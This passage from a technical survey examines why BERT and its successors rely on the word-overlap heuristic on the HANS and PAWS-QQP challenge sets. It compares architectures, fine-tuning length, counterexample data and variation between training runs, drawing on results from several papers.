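The 228 pairs are 0.06% of QQP, yet without them BERT lost 7.7 of the 9.8 points it had gained from the additional datasets. Random deletions had little effect, so the loss can be attributed to these particular pairs. Tu and colleagues conclude that the other datasets helped BERT learn more from the counterexamples already in QQP. The absolute scores are still poor. If BERT labelled all the paraphrases correctly, its overall accuracy of 45.9% with the 228 pairs means that it got about 25% of the non-paraphrases right, and 38.2% without them means about 14%.

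### Can models do without counterexamples?

Tu and colleagues conclude from these experiments that pre-training helps models generalise from a small number of counterexamples, but does not let them extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data. The first part of this conclusion is well supported. Deleting counterexamples lowered performance on both test sets far more than deleting random pairs did, and Min and colleagues found large gains from adding only 405 pairs.

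When the training set contains no counterexamples, the overlap heuristic and the intended rule fit the data equally well, so a low HANS score shows that the model learned the heuristic, not that it couldn't learn the intended rule. In Lovering and colleagues' grammaticality experiments, pre-trained models used the intended feature without any counterexamples when that feature was easy enough to extract. Counterexamples also don't have to cover the construction being tested. McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on other templates but withheld the one for subject-object swaps, and it still scored 100% on those swaps.

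Deleting the training pairs that support the heuristic lowered BERT-base's accuracy on HANS in one experiment. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, deleted all MNLI entailments with high overlap, as well as all contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis, which support another known shortcut. Ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data gave 54.3% on HANS, compared with 62.4% on the full data, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 58.9%. If a shortage of counterexamples were the whole problem, deleting pairs that support the heuristic should have helped as much as adding pairs that contradict it.

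If the high-overlap entailments are gone, all the remaining high-overlap pairs are non-entailments, so overlap predicts the label as well as before, but in the opposite direction. The training set therefore still has an easy shortcut, although Korakakis and colleagues present it as having none. A model that learned this reversed heuristic would answer "non-entailment" throughout HANS and score 50%. It would also fail on ordinary entailments in MNLI, which would explain much of the collapse there. Deleting only the 2,158 entailments with complete overlap is very unlikely to have lowered the MNLI score by 26 points, so Korakakis and colleagues must have defined "high" overlap loosely.

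The training method that Korakakis and colleagues propose, which blends a model's internal representations of easy and hard examples, reached 71.9% on HANS with the same data, so the remaining pairs still contained useful information about entailment. The paper gives only overall HANS accuracy for this experiment, without the separate figures for entailed and non-entailed pairs that would show whether ordinary fine-tuning had reversed the heuristic.

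## Comparisons of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa

Researchers can also test the overlap explanation by training BERT and its successors on the same MNLI or QQP pairs, so that only the pre-trained model differs. If BERT relies on overlap because sentence structure is harder to extract, a model whose pre-training makes structure easier to extract should do better on HANS and PAWS without any new counterexamples. Later models score much higher than BERT on HANS, but even the best of them misclassifies more than half of the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP.

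### How the models differ

Liu, Ott and colleagues at Facebook introduced RoBERTa in 2019. They kept BERT's architecture and its main training task, predicting masked words, but dropped the task of predicting whether one passage follows another. They also used much larger batches, masked different words each time a passage came up, and trained on about 160 GB of text, ten times as much as BERT.

ALBERT, by Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), is a version of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights. ALBERT-base has 11 million weights, a tenth as many as BERT-base, but it does about as much computation because it runs the text through twelve layers of the same width as BERT-base's.

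ELECTRA has a different exercise. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to fill in masked words, and its guesses replaced the originals in the text. In "the doctor saw the lawyer", for example, "saw" might become "paid". The main network then has to decide for every word whether it is original. If $D_t$ is the probability it gives to word $t$ being original, its loss on a passage is

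$$-\sum_{t\ \text{original}}\log D_t\;-\sum_{t\ \text{replaced}}\log(1-D_t)$$

BERT learns only from the 15% of words that the training program selects, while ELECTRA learns from every word by judging whether it has been replaced. The replacements are usually plausible, so spotting them often depends on how a word fits its exact place in the sentence. This might help ELECTRA with word order, though this is a guess.

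DeBERTa changes the attention mechanism. BERT adds each word's vector $w$ to a vector $p$ for its position before the first layer, so the first layer's attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is, up to scaling,

$$(w_i+p_i)\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,(w_j+p_j)^{\top}$$

and the same weights have to handle both words and positions. He, Liu and colleagues (2020) gave DeBERTa separate weights for the two. Its score is, again up to scaling,

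$$A_{ij}=Q^{c}_i\cdot K^{c}_j+Q^{c}_i\cdot K^{r}_{\delta(i,j)}+K^{c}_j\cdot Q^{r}_{\delta(j,i)}$$

where $c$ marks vectors for content, $r$ marks vectors for relative position, and $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance between the two words. The first term compares the words with each other, and the other two relate each word to the distance between them. Every layer therefore has direct access to word order.

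DeBERTaV3, by He, Gao and Chen (2021), combines DeBERTa's attention mechanism with ELECTRA's pre-training task. With it, the models cover all four combinations of the two attention mechanisms and two pre-training tasks, but test results are not available for every combination.

| | Ordinary attention | Separate content and position |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in masked words | BERT and RoBERTa: HANS and PAWS-QQP. ALBERT: HANS | DeBERTa: no known results |
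| Spot replaced words | ELECTRA: PAWS-QQP, and HANS only as part of an average | DeBERTaV3: parts of HANS, and an upper limit for PAWS-QQP |

No study appears to have tested all four designs on both sets with the same training procedure. Comparing DeBERTa with RoBERTa in this way would be the most direct test of whether the attention mechanism affects how models use word overlap.

### Scores after long fine-tuning

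Tu and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes. They fine-tuned each model for 20 passes over the data, kept the version with the best accuracy on ordinary development pairs, and averaged five runs. The table gives percentage accuracy, with standard deviations across runs for the two challenge sets.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pre-training | 67.9 | 49.9 ± 0.2 | 83.0 | 40.6 ± 1.9 |
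| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 ± 3.4 | 90.8 | 36.1 ± 0.8 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 ± 0.6 | 91.3 | 40.1 ± 1.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 91.5 | 42.6 ± 1.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 ± 1.6 | 89.0 | 39.5 ± 4.8 |

RoBERTa-large is 4.6 points more accurate than BERT-base on MNLI and 14.6 points more accurate on HANS. On PAWS-QQP the gain is only 3.4 points, less than RoBERTa-large's standard deviation between runs. RoBERTa-large also did worse than the other pre-trained models on QQP itself, where its scores varied by 3.1 points, so some of its runs probably went badly.

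The PAWS-QQP column is hard to interpret, because BERT without any pre-training beats both BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. This is not a sign of understanding. A program that ignores its input and answers "paraphrase" to a random share $q$ of the pairs has an expected accuracy of

$$0.282\,q+0.718\,(1-q)$$

which equals 40.6% when $q$ is about 0.72. The network without pre-training may simply have answered "paraphrase" less often than BERT-base did.

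### Model size, ALBERT and frozen weights

*Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) tested a wider range of model sizes on HANS. Most models were trained twice, once with Hugging Face's standard training program and once with the researchers' own program, which made four passes over MNLI. The figures are overall HANS accuracy in percent.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Hugging Face program | Own program |
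|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 42 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

Model size makes almost no difference to HANS accuracy up to BERT-medium, which gets about 80% on MNLI but hardly beats guessing on HANS. The smallest models follow the heuristic almost perfectly. *Learning from others' mistakes*, a 2020 paper on debiasing, reports that a very small BERT got at least 99% on every entailed part of HANS, but 0% on the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 1% on the non-entailed constituent pairs. BERT-base got 10% and 18% on those two non-entailed parts.

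The number of weights predicts a model's score poorly. ALBERT-base has as many weights as BERT-mini but scores about 16 points higher, so the network's depth and width, or its pre-training, must matter more than the number of distinct weights. RoBERTa-base matches BERT-large with about a third of the weights.

Changing the training program raised BERT-base's HANS score by 15 points, about as much as changing from BERT-base to RoBERTa-large did in Tu and colleagues' experiments. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI was about 84% with both programs. ALBERT-base led BERT-base by nearly 13 points with the Hugging Face program, but that lead disappeared with the other program. Bhargava and colleagues do not identify the cause, though they suspect that batch size explains why their own program gave more variable results. In earlier papers, they found HANS scores for ordinary BERT-base ranging from 50.0%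 to 62.5%. A ten-point difference between models from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

They also tried to make BERT learn more general rules by restricting what it could change or compare. In one experiment they used adapters, small trainable modules inserted in each layer while the pre-trained weights stay fixed. If fine-tuning on MNLI damages what BERT knows about syntax, adapters should prevent the damage. The results, from one run each, went the other way:

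| Model | MNLI: all weights | MNLI: adapters | HANS: all weights | HANS: adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.7 | 82.6 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| BERT-large | 85.9 | 84.8 | 72.0 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.5 | 86.3 | 73.1 | 57.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.3 | 90.4 | 80.0 | 75.9 |

This result counts against the idea that the models fail on HANS because fine-tuning erased their knowledge of syntax, since the original weights were intact. But adapters may learn more slowly, in which case longer training could close some of the gap.

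The other experiment used a Siamese network, in which BERT encoded the premise and hypothesis separately and a small classifier compared their average word vectors. The words of one sentence could no longer attend to those of the other, so the network could not match words directly. The best version, which used BERT-large, scored 78.7% on MNLI and 52.5% on HANS. Preventing direct matching evidently does not force a network to learn sentence structure. An average of word vectors is also a crude summary, and two sentences with the same words tend to have similar averages, so the classifier may still have been able to detect word overlap.

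The larger models may also make better use of difficult training pairs. Bhargava and colleagues first trained on a quarter of the MNLI pairs that were easy for a given model, then added increasing numbers of pairs on which it had shown low confidence in the correct label. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS with about 25% of the data, but lost its HANS accuracy when they added another 13%. They found no such subset for BERT-base. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on a single subset that they identified by testing on HANS.

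### Early and late scores on HANS

Bandel and colleagues measured how model size and training length interact. They trained each model six times, with different seeds and in most cases two learning rates, and reported medians after one pass over the data ("early") and after six ("late"). For NLI they used only the lexical overlap part of HANS. The table adds the gap used earlier for Min and colleagues' results, which is the sum of the two accuracies minus 100. It is zero for a model that cannot tell the labels apart and 100 for a perfect one. Each cell shows the early figure, then the late one.

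| Model | MNLI (%) | Entailed (%) | Not entailed (%) | HEUR score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 64.0 → 68.6 | 99.9 → 97.6 | 0.2 → 2.7 | 99.7 → 94.9 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| BERT-mini | 71.8 → 76.0 | 95.1 → 63.7 | 3.8 → 35.3 | 91.3 → 28.4 | −1.1 → −1.0 |
| BERT-medium | 79.0 → 81.0 | 84.6 → 70.8 | 13.4 → 33.7 | 71.2 → 37.1 | −2.0 → 4.5 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 0.9 → 5.5 |
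| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 18.7 → 50.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 9.1 → 74.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 7.2 | 81.2 → 92.0 |

RoBERTa-large averages 96% after six passes, so it has practically solved this part of HANS without any added counterexamples. Bandel and colleagues print its late HEUR score as 4.2, but this report uses 7.2, which is the difference between the two accuracies. Their paper also appears to have swapped the early HEUR scores of BERT-mini and BERT-medium, since the changes it prints for those models fit only if the two scores are exchanged. If it did, the correct early scores do not fall steadily with model size, and only BERT-large stands out among the BERT models of medium size and above.

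BERT-base shows why the HEUR score needs care. With longer training its score falls from 93.7 to 18.5, which looks like a model giving up the overlap heuristic. Its mean accuracy, however, barely changes:

$$\frac{97.3+3.6}{2}=50.5\qquad\qquad\frac{62.0+43.5}{2}=52.8$$

After one pass, BERT-base labelled nearly everything "entailment". After six, it gave that label to 62% of the true cases and 56.5% of the false ones, so it used the label much less often but was hardly any better at telling the two apart. The pattern is even clearer in BERT-mini, whose HEUR score falls by 63 points while its mean accuracy stays just below 50%. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models abandon the heuristic with longer training. This fits the two RoBERTa models and BERT-large, which also learned to separate the labels. For the smaller BERTs, the change is mostly the shift in label preference described among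 the rival explanations.

The result for BERT-base may depend on how it was trained. When Tu and colleagues trained it for up to 20 passes, it averaged 75.8% on the same part of HANS, so it may still have been learning after six passes.

Bhargava and colleagues found another sign that models lean towards "entailment" for reasons besides overlap. They added typing errors to 30% of the content words in MNLI pairs on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence in the correct label. Misspelled words no longer match exactly, so a model that relied only on overlap should have answered "entailment" less often. Instead, accuracy on entailments rose by 12 to 36 points and accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 29, depending on the model and the kind of error. Both models may treat "entailment" as a default when the input is hard to read. Bhargava and colleagues point out that the damaged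 pairs still shared some words, so overlap may have contributed too.

### ELECTRA and RoBERTa on PAWS-QQP

Bandel and colleagues followed the same procedure for QQP, this time with RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Overall accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on paraphrases and non-paraphrases, weighted by their shares of the pairs (28.2% and 71.8%).

| Model | QQP (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Non-paraphrases (%) | HEUR score | Gap | Overall (%) |
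|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 89.4 → 91.6 | 93.7 → 90.1 | 9.3 → 21.9 | 84.4 → 68.2 | 3.0 → 12.0 | 33.1 → 41.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 → 91.9 | 95.0 → 94.8 | 19.0 → 23.9 | 76.0 → 70.9 | 14.0 → 18.7 | 40.4 → 43.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | 87.7 → 90.1 | 93.2 → 91.6 | 6.2 → 10.6 | 87.0 → 81.0 | −0.6 → 2.2 | 30.7 → 33.4 |
| ELECTRA-base | 90.0 → 91.8 | 89.3 → 89.5 | 17.5 → 35.1 | 71.8 → 54.4 | 6.8 → 24.6 | 37.7 → 50.4 |
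| ELECTRA-large | 90.8 → 92.5 | 98.4 → 93.7 | 23.9 → 42.0 | 74.5 → 51.7 | 22.3 → 35.7 | 44.9 → 56.6 |

ELECTRA-large has the highest overall accuracy:

$$0.282\times 93.7+0.718\times 42.0=26.4+30.2=56.6$$

This is 15 points below the 72% that a program would get by always answering "not a paraphrase". That program would have a gap of zero, however, because it gives every pair the same answer. ELECTRA-large can tell the two kinds of pair apart to some extent, but it answers "paraphrase" far too often, for 94% of the paraphrases and 58% of the non-paraphrases. It therefore mislabels about 282 of the 486 non-paraphrases and only about 12 of the 191 paraphrases.

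The HEUR score is also misleading here. After six passes, RoBERTa-large is more accurate than RoBERTa-base on both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Its HEUR score is still slightly worse, because its lead is bigger on the paraphrases.

ELECTRA does better than RoBERTa at both shared sizes. After six passes, the large versions differ by 18 points on the non-paraphrases, and each score has a standard error of about two points due to the number of test pairs. This is the best evidence that ELECTRA's pre-training helps on PAWS, because both models had the same training pairs and number of passes. But the learning rates were not quite the same, and the comparison does not show which part of ELECTRA's pre-training made the difference.

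RoBERTa-large is close to perfect on the lexical overlap part of HANS but gets only 24% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS-QQP right. Pre-training alone did not make it attend to word order in both tasks. The gap is most likely due to QQP having fewer counterexamples than MNLI and PAWS sentences being longer and more complex. Tu and colleagues' experiments on training data support this explanation.

More recent results on PAWS are no better. The paraphrase detector introduced in *R-DEIM Net* (2026) gets 53.45% on PAWS after training on QQP. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score higher on either version, with about 56% on PAWS-Wiki and 72% on PAWS-QQP. Two further passes of training on PAWS pairs raised the detector's accuracy to 68.80%.

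### ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 on HANS

The evidence for ELECTRA on HANS is indirect. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained 19 models on RTE, an entailment dataset with only about 2,500 training pairs. They then tested the models on HANS and on SciTail, a dataset made from science questions, and published the average of the two scores.

| Model | RTE (%) | Average of SciTail and HANS (%) |
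|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.8 | 59.5 |
| BERT-large | 70.8 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 76.5 | 67.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| ELECTRA-small | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| ELECTRA-base | 80.1 | 74.0 |
| ELECTRA-large | 88.5 | 78.7 |

If the average gives both datasets equal weight, ELECTRA-large must have scored at least 57.5% on HANS, since it cannot have scored more than 100% on SciTail. Its HANS score could be much higher. ELECTRA-base averages six points more than RoBERTa-base, but the large versions are almost level, and either difference could come entirely from SciTail. Yang and colleagues conclude from their whole benchmark that the type of model matters more than its size, but their figures don't show whether this is true for HANS alone.

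DeBERTaV3 has scores on individual parts of HANS. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion weights, including DeBERTaV3 in two sizes. They made three passes over the data and averaged three runs for all but the largest models. For each test set, their detailed tables list only the model with the most favourable difference between its score there and its score on ordinary data. Two of the HANS entries are for DeBERTaV3:

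- DeBERTaV3-base, trained on MNLI, got 98.5% on the lexical overlap part, against 89.7% on MNLI itself.
- DeBERTaV3-large, trained on SNLI, got 71.2% on the constituent part, against 92.2% on SNLI.

DeBERTaV3-base's 98.5% is higher than the 96% RoBERTa-large got in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, and DeBERTaV3-base made half as many passes over the training data. But Gupta and colleagues report only one model per test, so RoBERTa may have done almost as well in their experiments. T5-11B, which has 11 billion weights and a different architecture, got 98.9% on the lexical overlap part after training on SNLI. High scores on this part are therefore not specific to DeBERTa's attention or ELECTRA's pretraining task.

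The other two parts of HANS remain difficult. Among all the models with at least 85% accuracy on ordinary data, the best scores were 70.3% on subsequences and 71.2% on constituents. These limits also apply to DeBERTaV3-base, so its accuracy on the whole of HANS can be at most

$$\frac{98.5+70.3+71.2}{3}=80.0$$

Gupta and colleagues' summary table gives 98.9% for "HANS (all)", but this must be the lexical overlap score again, since the best scores on the three parts average only 80.1%. RoBERTa-large shows a similar imbalance. If it scores 96% on lexical overlap, its overall scores of 77% to 82% in the experiments by Tu and Bhargava imply about 68% to 75% on the other two parts. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different training procedures.

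The imbalance is consistent with MNLI, where most counterexamples are of the lexical overlap type. The subsequence part also contains most of the garden-path sentences, which may be a second reason it is difficult.

None of the 19 models, including both sizes of DeBERTaV3, scored above 50.9% on PAWS-QQP. T5-11B scored 50.8%. ELECTRA-large did better in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because it was trained for twice as many passes over QQP. None of these models would score higher than a program that always answers "not a paraphrase".

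### Text, size, vocabulary and training length

BERT's successors perform better than BERT on HANS, but the cause is uncertain because the models differ in several ways. The figures below for text and vocabulary come from the papers that introduced the models.

| Model | Pre-training text | Vocabulary (word pieces) | Weights, base and large (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB, 3.3 billion words | 30,000 | 110 and 340 |
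| RoBERTa | 160 GB | 50,000 | 125 and 355 |
| ELECTRA | 33 billion word pieces for the large version | 30,000 | 110 and 335 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 160 GB | 128,000 | 184 and 435 |

Tu and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's advantage over BERT to pre-training on more text. The original RoBERTa experiments suggest that the training recipe matters at least as much on MNLI. When Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on roughly the same text as BERT, it scored 89.0% on MNLI, compared with 86.6% for BERT-large. Adding the rest of the text raised this to 89.3%, and longer pre-training raised it to 90.2%. Nobody appears to have tested the intermediate versions on HANS, where the extra text could matter more.

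*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) provides better evidence on the amount of pre-training text, using versions of RoBERTa pre-trained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. These models learned to represent linguistic features from fairly little text, but needed much more to prefer those features to superficial ones. Only the full RoBERTa-base, pre-trained on about 30 billion words, showed this preference with some regularity. This matches Min and colleagues' Missed Connection Hypothesis. The experiments used artificial classification tasks, so they don't show how much text a model needs for HANS.

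The models' weight counts are hard to compare because their vocabularies differ in size. DeBERTaV3-base has more weights than BERT-base, but more than half of them are in the table of vectors for its 128,000 word pieces. Outside these tables, the two networks are about the same size. RoBERTa also distinguishes capital letters, so a word capitalised at the start of a sentence may not match the same word elsewhere. Most of the BERT models in these experiments ignore capitalisation.

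The effect of model size depends on training length. After one pass over MNLI, RoBERTa-base gets 10% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right and RoBERTa-large gets 81%. After six passes, RoBERTa-base reaches 77%. The base model mainly learns these pairs later, so a comparison after one pass understates what it can learn. Any comparison at a fixed number of passes mixes how fast a model learns with how much it can learn.

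Larger ELECTRA models did clearly better on a third task that Bandel and colleagues studied, which was to decide whether a question could be answered from a short passage. They collected 365 questions, some answerable and some not, and had annotators reword them to share most of their words with the passage. After six passes over the training data, the small, base and large models were all right on 90 to 91% of the answerable questions, but their accuracy on the unanswerable ones was 33%, 55% and 72% respectively. Accuracy was almost the same after one pass, so training length had little effect here. The larger models had not just become more inclined to answer "no", since accuracy on the answerable questions stayed level.

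Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models start with an advantage from pre-training, because they are better at learning from rare kinds of text. To test this, they took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and used three versions of GPT-2, an older language model, to identify the most and least probable fifth. They then measured how well BERT and RoBERTa predicted each word when it was masked. Their measure was perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. For a sentence of $n$ words, it is usually

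$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid\text{all the other words})\right)$$

| Model | Probable sentences: base → large | Improbable sentences: base → large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 → 2.4 | 11.2 → 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2.4 → 2.2 | 14.1 → 9.4 |

The large versions improved mainly on the improbable sentences, by 15% for BERT and 33% for RoBERTa. This is only weak support for the suggestion, because there was little room to improve on the probable sentences and an unusual Wikipedia sentence is very different from a counterexample in MNLI. The smaller models also fit the pattern badly. Perplexity on the improbable sentences fell much more from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, from 75.6 to 16.0, yet neither model could separate the two labels on HANS.

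*UNMASK* compares BERT-base and RoBERTa-base more directly, by editing the input rather than using a challenge set. Its program proposes surface patterns that predict a label in MNLI. One language model then rewrites sentence pairs to remove a pattern without changing the relation between the sentences, and another checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, none of them associated with "contradiction". Better pre-training apparently removes only some shortcuts.

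The recent HANS baselines for BERT-base in *UNMASK* (52.4%) and in Korakakis and colleagues' paper (62.4%) are both below the 69% that Bhargava and colleagues reached in 2021 by changing only the training program. Bandel and colleagues recommend using large models with enough fine-tuning as the baseline for any method meant to reduce reliance on overlap. By that standard, a method that raises BERT-base from 52% to 65% on HANS has not been shown to do more than longer training would.

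## Repeated training runs and what differs inside the models

Two BERT models can score very differently on HANS even when trained with the same code on the same data. If training on MNLI always produced the overlap heuristic, repeated runs should all fail in the same way. Measuring the variation between runs therefore tests the shortcut explanation and shows how many runs a fair comparison between architectures needs.

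### One hundred BERT models

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights and made three passes over the same data. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models behaved similarly on the MNLI development set. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels, and others are non-entailments with high word overlap, including one whose hypothesis swaps two names from the premise.

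The same models scored from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On subject-object swaps alone, they scored from 0% to 66%. Scores on the other parts of HANS varied much less. The models got 1 to 14% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, 3 to 24% of the non-entailed constituent pairs, and at least 93% of the entailed pairs in each part.

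A shift in label preference cannot explain the spread on lexical overlap, because the best run was much better than the worst at telling the two labels apart. Accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged only from 93% to 98%, so the gap, calculated as before, was at most 5 + 98 − 100 = 3 for the worst run and at least 55 + 93 − 100 = 48 for the best.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the variation comes from the shape of the loss surface, which is the training loss as a function of the model's weights. They think this surface has many low points that are about equally good for MNLI, and that small random differences decide which one a run reaches. They did not examine the surface itself. As remedies, they suggest models with stronger built-in preferences between rules, or training data that covers more constructions, so that fewer low points correspond to models that ignore those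 constructions.

### Why HANS scores vary more than MNLI scores

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained eight models ten times each on SNLI and MNLI together and tested them on 15 NLI datasets. BERT-base's scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on a test of numerical reasoning. The HANS figure is much smaller than the 12 points above because it covers the whole test set. Non-entailed lexical-overlap examples make up a sixth of HANS, so a deviation of 12 points on them contributes only about two points to the overall figure.

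To find the source of the variation, Zhou and colleagues split it into two terms. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run labels example $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. For $N$ examples, the variance of the accuracy between runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{Acc})=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j)$$

The first term measures how unstable the individual predictions are, and the second measures how much they change together. The table gives the square root of each term for BERT-base, in percentage points.

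| | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| From individual predictions | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| From predictions changing together | 0.16 | 1.51 |

Squaring the values in the middle row and multiplying by the number of examples gives the average variance of a single prediction, about 0.03 on both datasets. BERT's answers to individual pairs are therefore no less stable on HANS than on MNLI. The changes on MNLI are scattered over unrelated sentences and mostly cancel out, while those on HANS affect many similar pairs at once.

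HANS's repetitive templates inflate the variance between training runs compared with a more diverse test. But if two runs produce models that give different answers on hundreds of subject-object swaps, those models handle swaps differently, which is the kind of difference HANS is meant to detect.

Variation between runs on ordinary test data is much weaker evidence that the models differ in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times and found a standard deviation of 0.149 points in test accuracy, close to the 0.145 expected if all errors were independent. Runs that did well on one half of the test set did hardly any better than average on the other half, so the higher-scoring runs were not better models. Jordan found that this no longer holds when the test data come from a different distribution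 than the training data, as HANS does for models trained on MNLI.

Differences in stopping point also do not fully explain why the runs differ. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to choose the best checkpoint in each run and tested on the rest. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only slightly, from 1.57 to 1.51 points.

### The same experiment with RoBERTa

In the master's thesis *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, Diender (2023) repeated the design with 30 RoBERTa-base models and compared them with the 100 BERTs. The table gives the range of percentage accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, with the mean in brackets.

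| Construction | BERT, 100 runs | RoBERTa, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0–66 (19) | 67–99 (91) |
| Prepositional phrase (lexical overlap) | 4–76 (41) | 67–90 (83) |
| Relative clause (lexical overlap) | 9–67 (33) | 57–86 (77) |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 12–72 (45) | 53–82 (67) |
| Passive | 0–4 (1) | 1–41 (18) |
| Prepositional phrase (subsequence) | 0–35 (12) | 34–67 (50) |
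| Clause introduced by "unless" etc. | 14–70 (41) | 39–91 (60) |
| Main clause beside such a clause | 0–3 (0) | 0–1 (0) |

On subject-object swaps, the worst RoBERTa run beat the best BERT run. RoBERTa's scores also varied less than BERT's on swaps (a standard deviation of 6 points against 17) but more on passives (10 points against 1). The random seed seems to matter most for constructions that a model has partly learned. RoBERTa is close to a perfect score on swaps and has only begun to handle passives, where nearly every BERT run fails completely.

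RoBERTa's better pre-training did not make its runs more alike on MNLI than BERT's. Diender found that, among the pairs that at least one of two BERT runs gets wrong, typically about two thirds are errors the runs share, compared with about half for two RoBERTa runs.

### Straight lines between fine-tuned models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the loss surface that McCoy and colleagues had only conjectured about. They used the same 100 MNLI models and fine-tuned another 100 BERTs on QQP. For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they built a series of intermediate models by mixing the weights:

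$$\theta_\alpha=\alpha\,\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

At $\alpha=0.5$, for example, every weight is the average of the two originals. They measured each mixture's loss on 512 ordinary development pairs, in steps of 0.1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin of the loss surface. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

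$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\max_{\alpha}\left[L(\theta_\alpha)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\right]$$

If both models had a loss of 0.45 and their average had 0.60, the barrier would be at least 0.15 high. This measure can miss a rise in loss between two low points. With losses of 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50 along the line, it misses the rise to 0.45 because no point is higher than the ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore calculated the barrier height for every stretch of the line and took the largest value, which they call the convexity gap. They then used a standard clustering method to sort the models into two groups, with small gaps between models in the same group.

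| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI models: accuracy on MNLI (%) | 84.4 | 83.9 |
| MNLI models: non-entailed lexical overlap in HANS (%) | 30.1 | 9.6 |
| QQP models: F1 on QQP (%) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| QQP models: F1 on PAWS-QQP (%) | 43.6 | 42.4 |

Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller group, 12 of the 100 MNLI models, as treating a sentence like an unordered bag of words. Models in the larger group did better on lexical overlap but tended to do worse on the non-entailed constituent pairs. That fits a model that recognises phrases but wrongly treats them as entailed, since the constituent heuristic requires some knowledge of syntax. The researchers call the better models "generalizing", but the larger group's average of 30% is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

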